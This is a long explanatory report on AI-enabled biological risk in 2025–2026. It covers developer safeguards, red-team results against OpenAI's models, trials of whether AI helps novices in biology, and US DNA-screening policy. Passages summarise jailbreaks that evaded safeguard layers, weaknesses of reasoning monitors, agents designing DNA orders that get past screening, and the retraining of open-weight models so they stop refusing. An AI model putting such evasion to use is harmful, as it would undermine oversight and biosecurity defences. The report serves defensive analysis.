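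In June, Heidecke had told Axios that these systems would need "near perfection", and that even one failure in 100,000 would be too many. The published results fell well short of that on the hardest cases. The model gave a safe response to 87.9% of difficult prompts written by biosafety specialists, and the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous material in a separate set of difficult examples. If the two layers failed independently, about 2% of such attempts would get past both (0.121 × 0.162). OpenAI had filled these tests with hard cases, including some that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor, so the rate for ordinary requests should be much lower. But a good jailbreak might defeat both layers at once.

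Outside testers found weaknesses before the launch. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three partial vulnerabilities. It worried that the defences depended so heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use that this monitoring could become a single point of failure, though it judged the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

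GPT-5 was harder to protect because OpenAI also offered it to software developers to build into their own products. OpenAI may not know who uses those products, so it gave developers a way to tag each of their users and could block individuals. Nineteen biologists spent about 380 hours attacking this version and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI considered three of them practically useful for making a weapon, and said its monitor would have blocked those. The UK institute found one jailbreak that evaded every layer of protection, which OpenAI was still patching when it published its report.

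*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* said that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence of fairly robust safeguards, but not "a full valid safety case". According to Fortune (2025), the Future of Life Institute's summer index found that every major AI company, including OpenAI, still lacked a robust safety strategy.

OpenAI accepted that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after release. It considered the remaining risk small enough because such jailbreaks are hard to find, an attacker would need the model's help for weeks or months, and OpenAI expected to notice and ban the attacker in that time. A two-day trial of the enforcement system gave the last point some support, since staff reviewed and banned the account of every active red-teamer. But a banned user can open another account, and although OpenAI said it had measures against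 this, it published no figures on how well they worked. The outside tests were also much shorter than the campaigns OpenAI was worried about. The evidence supports the view that misuse had become difficult and risky for the user, which is weaker than the claim that users "cannot" cause severe harm.

### Other developers and later models

Other leading developers gave defenders less notice, though Anthropic's February forecast was the most similar to OpenAI's. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published with the model on 1 August, stated that Deep Think had reached an "early alert threshold" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google had not determined whether the model could significantly help a poorly resourced attacker cause mass casualties, and it added safeguards as a precaution. This was similar to OpenAI's July designation, but Google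 had published no forecast comparable to OpenAI's in June. Fortune reported that xAI released Grok 4 in July without a safety report, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August. Yet Grok 4 scored 45.8% on the text-only version of SecureBio's virology test, about the same as o3 and GPT-5. Any time that OpenAI's safeguards gave defenders therefore also depended on xAI's safeguards. The critic who compared the companies found that xAI had not explained what its "filters" against biological and chemical misuse were or how well they worked.

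By April 2026, OpenAI had dropped its caveat about definitive evidence, writing only that it was "continuing to treat" GPT-5.5 as High in biology. The new model was stronger and beat all the human expert scores on SecureBio's knowledge tests, but it still scored below the experts' consensus at repairing laboratory protocols. In scenarios relevant to national security, US government testers found no broad improvement over an unrestricted version of GPT-5 in how much it could help biology experts. None of these tests measured its effect on novices, so readers cannot tell from the firmer wording whether OpenAI had resolved its earlier doubt or simply stopped mentioning it.

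OpenAI's wording has varied since then. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), for a specialist model offered only to vetted organisations, states that the test results "met our threshold for High capability", but also describes OpenAI as "treating" the model as High. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) returned to "treating" for all three of its models, including the cheapest. Because the designation now covered the whole range, outsiders could no longer use it to tell which of OpenAI's new models posed the greatest biological risk.

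## July 2025 to summer 2026: expert forecasts and trials of whether AI helps novices in biology

Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their safeguards in 2025 without having shown that their models could help a novice make a biological weapon, so a health agency deciding whether to spend money on the basis of their warnings had good reason to want outside evidence. Over the following year, researchers published a large survey of experts and three trials with novices. Access to AI greatly improved novices' answers on computer-based biology tasks, but in the largest laboratory trial it made no clear difference to whether they finished the work.

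### What experts expected

The most detailed expert estimates came in July 2025, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude.) The institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 "superforecasters", generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI reached various capabilities.

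| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with protected closed models and mandatory synthesis screening | 0.4% |

Superforecasters gave similar answers on AI capabilities. A rise from 0.3% to 1.5% would mean at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year (0.012 × 100,000). But the figures are rough. For example, the median estimate was higher if an AI model did well on a test than if half of all non-experts could make a live virus, though the second is surely more alarming.

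The last row was probably the most useful to defenders. The experts thought the added risk would fall by about nine-tenths if developers kept their most advanced models' weights private and guarded against jailbreaks, and major economies made DNA suppliers screen their customers and orders. Governments could require screening without first deciding whether the AI companies' forecasts were right.

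The experts were badly wrong about timing. Most expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and most participants did not expect AI to match the top virology team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. OpenAI's February 2025 forecast that its models would soon reach High capability looks much better, though the company could test models that the experts had never seen.

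The yearly risk had not necessarily risen to 1.5% already. OpenAI's forecast was about real help to novices, whereas o3 had passed a written test. Experts who imagined a model doing so well may have assumed that it would also be useful to an amateur in a laboratory, an assumption researchers were about to test.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The models included Claude Opus 4 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5.

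Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked without technical guidance on five tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI having cut novices' success rate by three-quarters or having more than doubled it.

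Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% of people grew cells successfully, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among those who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. The AI group also grew its cells successfully about six days sooner and got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

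The researchers also combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). This suggests a modest benefit, but it deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

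People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, because the models frequently gave them incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Those who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less confident in it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

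These results surprised most forecasters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict them. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%, perhaps because people who do this work daily forget how hard it is to learn.

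Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results. Their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, including one caused by a laboratory accident, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. These forecasters had overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory, whereas those in the earlier survey had underestimated how fast it would improve on tests.

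### Two smaller studies

A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, gave a more worrying result but far weaker evidence. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory (*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, 2025). The task, which took about three days, was to modify bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Five employees could use only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT running OpenAI's o1 model. OpenAI provided the models, according to Los Alamos.

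On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. If AI had made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues said the study was too small for statistically significant results. They also found the task too easy to distinguish the two groups well. Specialists had helped participants who got stuck.

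The pilot was more useful for showing how AI can fail a beginner. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could respond to video and speech kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. The o1 model seemed to fix this, but some volunteers said its long answers slowed them down.

The strongest evidence of uplift came from tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten had no scientific background and answered written questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and they typically did one long task each, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.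 Those with AI could combine several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

The researchers reported that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, which slightly overstates the gain. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. On a test about dangerous human pathogens, novices scored 41.3% with AI and 10.4% without it, while experts using the internet scored 31.0%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

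The one clear exception was a long virology design task, on which people with AI scored 53.4% and people without it scored 58.2%. The researchers had given participants the key scientific paper, so they did not need AI to find it. The result is also hard to interpret because part of the instructions was missing and the models sometimes refused to help. On many of the other tests, the models did better alone than novices did with them, which suggests that the novices were not using the models' full ability.

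| | Cambridge laboratory trial | Los Alamos pilot | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 10 | 57 |
| AI models | Leading models of mid-2025 | ChatGPT with o1 | Several, mostly from the first half of 2025 |
| Success or accuracy without AI | 6.6% | 1 of 5 | About 5% |
| Success or accuracy with AI | 5.2% | 3 of 5 | Just over 17% |
| Estimated effect (95% confidence interval) | Success rate multiplied by 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | No interval reported | Odds multiplied by 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

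Zhang and colleagues also concluded that the models' safeguards had barely slowed people down, because 89.6% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. However, some participants may have met refusals without mentioning them. The figure is also weak evidence about the stricter protections that Anthropic introduced in May 2025, because only 11% of participants used Opus 4.

The studies measured different skills, so their results do not contradict each other. A novice with AI may write a much better answer but still contaminate the cells in a lab. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) reviewed the evidence in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* and concluded that AI uplift exists but mainly affects digital work. They cautioned against comparing the sizes of the effects directly.

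### Reading the null result

The Cambridge trial used models that Anthropic and OpenAI had placed under stricter safeguards as a precaution. More than four-fifths of the participants had studied science or technology subjects, so they resembled the people with basic technical backgrounds described in Anthropic's threshold. This makes the trial better evidence about novices than the written planning exercises and short quizzes that the companies had used. But it does not refute the precautionary designations, because it couldn't rule out the capability either.

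The main reason is that so few people finished. Active Site had expected about 19% of participants to succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rates it observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Suppose a health official thought before the trial that there was a 20% chance that AI doubled novices' odds of success and an 80% chance that it made no difference. The trial would miss a real doubling 64% of the time, and would correctly find no effect about 95% of the time if there was none. After the null result, the official should still put the chance of a doubling at about 14%. If the official had instead seen a 20% chance of a tripling, that should fall to about 7%. The AI group did slightly worse than the control group, which would lower both figures a little more. The trial is therefore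 fairly good evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one.

The trial also differed from what an attacker would face. It was easier in some ways, because participants received a working laboratory and the necessary materials, did the steps as separate tasks and worked on a simplified version of the DNA assembly. It was harder in others, because they had only four hours of training in how to use AI and could work only during the sessions, whereas a determined person could study at home and continue for months. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

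Even a perfect trial in mid-2025 would have been weak evidence about the models of 2026. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and the think tank RAND, examined transcripts of the Cambridge participants' conversations with AI. It found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so inexperience with laboratory work was not the only thing holding participants back. The accuracy of models' advice rose between mid-2025 and 2026. Some of the novices' failures may have come from mistakes that newer models no longer make, though better advice alone would not improve their manual skills.

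Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* described the trial as a "snapshot" of mid-2025 and a baseline for later measurements. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict the results of a repeat trial. The median forecast was that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Forecasters' median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak rose to 0.7% if a repeat were to find that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They expected slow progress, as had most forecasters in the earlier survey, who predicted that AI would not match o3's virology result until after 2030.

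The Cambridge trial ended in August 2025, but its results came out in February 2026. A government that waited for firm evidence from each such trial before preparing would always be judging the previous year's AI.

### The dispute over hands-on skill

Well before these trials, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that existing studies were at an early stage, often speculative, or limited in their methods and openness. The earlier trials that Chan and colleagues review support this caution. In a study of 100 people, OpenAI found at most a mild and statistically insignificant benefit from GPT-4, and RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without AI.

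Some sceptics also doubt that a lack of knowledge is what prevents attacks. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to show what usually stops people. US universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is still the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, said most of what should be done to reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. In September 2026, MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* reported that quite a few scientists still considered existing measures sufficient.

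Worried experts reply that practical inexperience is a poor safeguard. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) drew on about 60 years of laboratory experience among SecureBio's scientists to argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. ("Tacit knowledge" is know-how that people usually pick up through practice.) The Cambridge trial gives them some support, because growing cells was supposed to depend heavily on such know-how, and more than half of the novices managed it without AI. Chan and colleagues also describe an analysis showing that current models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA, though this does not show that a novice could follow the guidance successfully.

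Automation could also reduce the need for practical skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments and operate the instruments. People still built the laboratory, prepared its materials and fixed some of its equipment. Turner notes that the work does not show that novices could do anything dangerous, but the person who wants an experiment in this laboratory need not have the skill to carry it out.

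Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors, such as a disgruntled virologist, than about untrained people. Transformer also reported that, in tests by Google and Anthropic, models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices by agreeing with them too readily and leaving out detail. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training may also gain more than complete beginners, since they can ask precise questions and recognise bad answers. None of the three trials gave AI to experienced biologists. Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold and OpenAI's High threshold also concern people with little training, so even a clear answer on whether AI helps novices would not cover the group that many experts fear most.

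On the published evidence, the sceptics are right that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into capable laboratory workers. But the worried experts have the better argument about what to do next, because stronger screening would hinder experts as well as novices, and arranging it would take longer than the wait for a new model.

### Rising scores and the open-weight lag

SecureBio tracks progress with its Bio Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on several tests into a single score. The tests range from troubleshooting experiments to writing code for laboratory robots. The index uses the same method as Epoch AI's index of general capability, and SecureBio publishes it on a dashboard that covers nine AI companies and more than three years. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, scores have clearly risen across successive generations of models.

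The index covers only work done on a computer, and a low score may reflect effective safeguards rather than weak ability. Some newer models score below older ones from the same developer because they refuse to answer dangerous questions. In SecureBio's April 2026 assessment of GPT-5.5, for example, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on dangerous human pathogens, but did better than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered.

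Results on individual tests are similar. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the virology troubleshooting test, while o3 had scored 43.8% a year earlier. Chan and colleagues report that every AI agent in another set of tests beat the median expert at three tasks, including designing DNA orders that would get past screening. That could weaken screening, one of the measures the surveyed experts had relied on to bring the risk back down. However, Transformer reported that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, no model could reliably design orders that both escaped screening and worked.

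Open-weight models largely determine how soon such abilities spread beyond developers' control. The blog post *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* cited Epoch AI's estimate that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months in general capability. The post added that this estimate relied on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch put the gap at eight points on its index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An open-weight model eight points behind GPT-5.5 would therefore be about as capable overall as GPT-5, which OpenAI had treated as High in August 2025.

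The lag between closed and open models could be longer or shorter in biology than the general figure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, but that is a different skill. The evidence in biology shows a lag but not its length in months. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored higher on the virology test than any other model, open or closed, that SecureBio had tested. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, forecast that gaps in data would widen the lag. If so, defenders might have more time than the general figure suggests, though it would be risky to plan on it.

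For specialised biological tools, there is often no lag. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Leaving dangerous material out of a tool's training data offers limited protection. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans, but other researchers later trained it further and gave it a modest ability to analyse one such virus.

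For now, such tools are hard for amateurs to use. Transformer's reporter, who has a PhD in neuroscience, struggled to interpret results from a well-known protein database. General-purpose AI agents may remove that obstacle. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent failed to run a biological design tool, but by April 2026 SecureBio judged GPT-5.5 to be among the best models at working with such tools. GPT-5.5 often refused the more dangerous requests, but someone with an equally capable open-weight model could train that model not to refuse.

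## May 2025 to November 2026: what biosecurity organisations and governments did

Synthesis screening depends less on which AI model an attacker has than any other defence that OpenAI and outside experts asked for in 2025. The United States tightened its screening rules after the companies' warnings, but officials had begun that work years earlier and let it stall while the companies were designating one model after another. The policy they published in November 2026 does not cover buyers without federal funding.

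### Screening before the warnings

People worried about synthetic DNA long before ChatGPT. In 2002, scientists in New York made a working poliovirus from synthetic genetic material, and one of them called the work a warning about terrorism. Four years later, a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to buy a small piece of the smallpox genome. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that some DNA suppliers were already screening orders voluntarily by then, partly so that any government rules would be well reasoned. Five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, and the US government published voluntary guidance in 2010.

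The first US screening rule tied to federal funding came from concern about AI, though not from the warnings of 2025. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that led to a national screening framework in April 2024. Under the framework, anyone with federal funding for life-science research could buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screened orders. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, suppliers would check sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the letters of genetic code) from 26 April 2025, and those of at least 50 from 13 October 2026.

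Suppliers and universities prepared for those dates. Eurofins Genomics, a DNA supplier, explained the framework to its customers and warned them that the rules on short sequences would tighten in October 2026. Rutgers University told its researchers that from 26 April every supplier had to publish a statement of compliance and screen its orders. The government had set the April date in 2024, before the first forecasts from Anthropic and OpenAI, which came two months before the requirements took effect.

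### The order of 5 May 2025

Nine days after the first stage was due to begin, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order cannot have been a response to Anthropic's activation of ASL-3, which came 17 days later. The February forecasts could in principle have influenced it, but the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) justified the order by the danger of gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter pathogens in ways that can make them more harmful.

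The 90-day deadline passed on 3 August 2025, and the White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. In June 2026, Epstein and colleagues judged that the order had revoked the funding requirement and left the future of screening uncertain.

A White House official defended the change in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), calling the Biden-era policy inadequate and technically limited. The criticism has some merit, since the eventual replacement is stricter, but the administration cast doubt on the old rule long before it had a new one. It had just done so when OpenAI called for stronger screening in June 2025, and the US government's only binding requirement remained uncertain until well after OpenAI had designated ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and several later models as High.

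### Meetings and statements in the summer of 2025

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, held a roundtable on AI and biology in Washington on 12 June 2025, three weeks after Anthropic activated ASL-3 and six days before OpenAI's forecast. More than 50 people attended, including congressional staff and officials from a national commission on biotechnology. They favoured several layers of defence, such as screening, better detection and preparations to limit the damage if prevention failed. The federation organised it as part of a wider series on AI and global risks, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, so there is little reason to think ASL-3 prompted it.

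The roundtable produced policy options rather than commitments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) proposed, for example, that the government build the capacity to measure quickly how much AI helps people with biological tasks. One participant complained that the research shaping policy in 2025 came out in 2024 and used models from 2022. The federation published that complaint in January 2026, seven months after the meeting.

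The White House released its AI Action Plan in July 2025, the same month as ChatGPT agent. The administration proposed in the plan that federally funded institutions use only DNA suppliers that screen, and that the government enforce this. Both ideas were already in the May order or the 2024 framework. In August 2026, the White House official cited the plan as evidence that the administration had been working on biological risk for over a year. The plan is stronger evidence that officials took the subject seriously than that OpenAI's designation had changed their minds. However, OpenAI had briefed the administration privately, so its influence may have been larger than the public documents suggest.

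OpenAI held its biodefence summit the same month. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that more than 50 government experts came to the company's San Francisco headquarters to discuss how its systems could help with biological defence. Teran writes in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* that non-governmental organisations also took part, and that participants gave some attention to reducing the risk of misuse. Neither account reports that the summit led to a new budget, rule or programme at any organisation that attended. OpenAI later offered government agencies a specialist biology model, but that was a change in what OpenAI supplied.

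Teran's article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) shows how a biosecurity non-profit first reacted to a High designation. She praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and called its approach a model for the industry. She also asked how well OpenAI's safeguards would resist jailbreaks, how the company would vet researchers who wanted fuller access, and how quickly it would catch someone misusing the model. OpenAI's warning had the biosecurity field's attention, but Teran addressed her recommendations to AI developers and announced no change in NTI's own work.

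### The Senate bill and the AI leaders' letter

On 29 January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe it as the first bipartisan bill to require nucleic acid synthesis screening in the private sector. The bill would bind suppliers whether or not their customers had federal money, unlike the 2024 framework, which worked through research grants.

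A law of this kind would also affect foreign suppliers, who would have to comply to sell to US buyers. Those buyers account for about 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US rules could plausibly reduce the risk from around half of all orders worldwide.

S. 3741 came after the AI companies' warnings, but the idea for it came from earlier efforts. Members of Congress had introduced bills on gene synthesis in July 2023, and the sponsors of S. 3741 wanted it to match the provisions of the May 2025 order. The warnings may still have increased support for the bill.

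AI company leaders publicly backed mandatory screening in early June 2026, four months after the bill appeared. In an open letter, they joined life scientists and former officials in asking legislators to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and for the machines that make them. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as leaders of American DNA manufacturers. (FAI, the Foundation for American Innovation, is a think tank that helped organise the letter.)

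This request was much more useful than OpenAI's a year earlier, because it named who should act. The manufacturers' support makes commercial sense, since screening costs money and a firm that screens voluntarily has to compete with firms that don't.

At least one legislator used the letter. On 24 June, Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, about the biological risks of AI and the trade in synthetic DNA. He quoted the signatories' statement that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons might "meaningfully erode". This is unusually clear evidence that a warning from AI developers reached a legislator, though the only action he took in response was to write to Kratsios.

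Members of the House of Representatives introduced their own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, on 31 August. It went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026), a page on the bill-tracking site Policy Soup. The timing is consistent with the AI leaders' letter having helped, but doesn't prove that it did. Neither bill has become law. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* recommends that the sponsors merge the two bills and aim to pass the merged bill early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to introduce it as a new bill.

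### The policy of November 2026

The policy the White House published on 5 November 2026 keeps the basic design of the framework it replaced. Organisations and researchers who receive federal life-science funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA in a laboratory), from certified suppliers. The main difference is that the government will now check whether the suppliers' screening works.

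| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest sequence screened | 200 nucleotides at first; 50 from October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Evidence that suppliers comply | Their own statements | Verification and testing by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Covered their sale | New machines must also refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised |
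| Suspicious orders | Suppliers asked to report them | Screening systems also report them directly to authorities such as the FBI |
| Full effect | Planned for October 2026 | October 2027 |

Suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Purchasing offices therefore have a strong reason to use certified suppliers.

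Under the old timetable, however, screening of 50-nucleotide sequences would have started in October 2026. The new policy takes full effect a year later, more than two and a half years after OpenAI's first biology warning. If the administration had kept the old framework in force while it wrote a better one, defenders would have had at least the weaker rule in the meantime.

The policy's largest gap is that it does not require suppliers to screen privately funded buyers. An estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to have a government grant. The policy can hinder such a person only indirectly, if suppliers that already screen some customers decide to screen them all. NTI notes that nothing requires them to, and that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the expense. The May 2025 order had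 raised the possibility of extending screening to research without federal funding, but the policy only encourages it.

王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reported how three US specialists reacted to the new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the policy but warned that sequences shorter than 50 nucleotides remain a weakness. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or exchange those machines, but they do not have to.

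Gronvall also thought screening was only one tool among many, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. This is a fair objection to treating the policy as the main answer to the AI companies' warnings, because screening can stop some attacks but doesn't help people once an outbreak has begun.

It is hard to tell how much the warnings influenced the policy. The policy came after them and goes well beyond a statement. But the White House issued it under the May 2025 order, which already called for a stricter framework, so the warnings can at most have affected its timing or content. There is some evidence that AI made officials pay more attention in 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the administration became more willing to oversee new models that spring, after some proved capable of hacking into computer networks. By August, OpenAI had given a series of briefings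 on biological risk to the White House and half a dozen agencies. The concern about hacking and the briefings may have helped officials finish a policy that was already a year overdue. If so, alarm about cyberattacks probably helped biosecurity as much as the biology forecasts did.

### AI among the other causes

Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, including reports, bills and letters, compared with three from 2006 to 2018. Fourteen of the 18 came before Anthropic and OpenAI published their first forecasts in February 2025. Only S. 3741 came after Anthropic activated ASL-3. The list stops in early 2026, so it leaves out Ossoff's letter, the House bill and the November policy, but most of the actions would still predate the forecasts if those three were added.

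Even so, politicians and officials had evidently worried about AI and biology for more than two years before a developer forecast that its own models would cross a threshold. One of the earliest items is an October 2022 letter in which Representative Anna Eshoo urged the White House to address biosecurity risks from AI. The 2023 executive order was about AI, and in February 2024 NIST announced work on tools to defend synthetic biology against misuse of AI.

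Mehta and Hopkins explain the acceleration with a theory from the political scientist John Kingdon, who argued that policy changes when a recognised problem, a workable solution and favourable politics coincide. They count AI as part of the problem, alongside the COVID pandemic and the viruses that scientists had rebuilt from synthetic DNA. The solution had matured over years of voluntary screening. The politics improved as US intelligence agencies reported on foreign biological weapons programmes and DNA companies came to support regulation. Federal agents' discovery of an illegal laboratory near Las Vegas added to the pressure.

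Mehta and Hopkins do not mention ASL-3 or OpenAI's High designation, but they cite an Anthropic system card and a 2024 OpenAI study when they argue that AI now touches nearly every step of making a biological weapon. The companies' published tests have therefore informed the case for screening, even if their designations have not. Their account is an interpretation of events rather than a measurement, and both work at a Johns Hopkins centre that advocates screening. Still, the dates support their view that AI was one cause among several.

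The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024, before any of the forecasts. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a binding rule that would cover every business selling or making synthetic DNA and RNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue. As written, the rule is broader than the US policy because it would apply regardless of who funds the buyer. But Mehta and Hopkins do not expect the EU to adopt it until 2027, and they do not connect it to the developers' warnings.

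### What AI developers paid for or supplied

OpenAI has helped others prepare as well as asking them to. In April 2026, it introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research. In May, it launched Rosalind Biodefense, a trusted-access programme that gives vetted organisations sponsored use of the model and helps them build defensive tools. It also opened the model to selected US government bodies and allies that work on public health and biodefence.

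OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes the first users, who work on several kinds of defence. Fourth Eon Biosecurity is developing systems that screen DNA orders by what the sequence would do, so that they can recognise dangerous designs that match no known pathogen. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying how AI could help its scientists choose candidates for new medical treatments. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines, has access for its effort to develop a vaccine within 100 days of a new threat. OpenAI has also invested in Valthos, a biodefence start-up.

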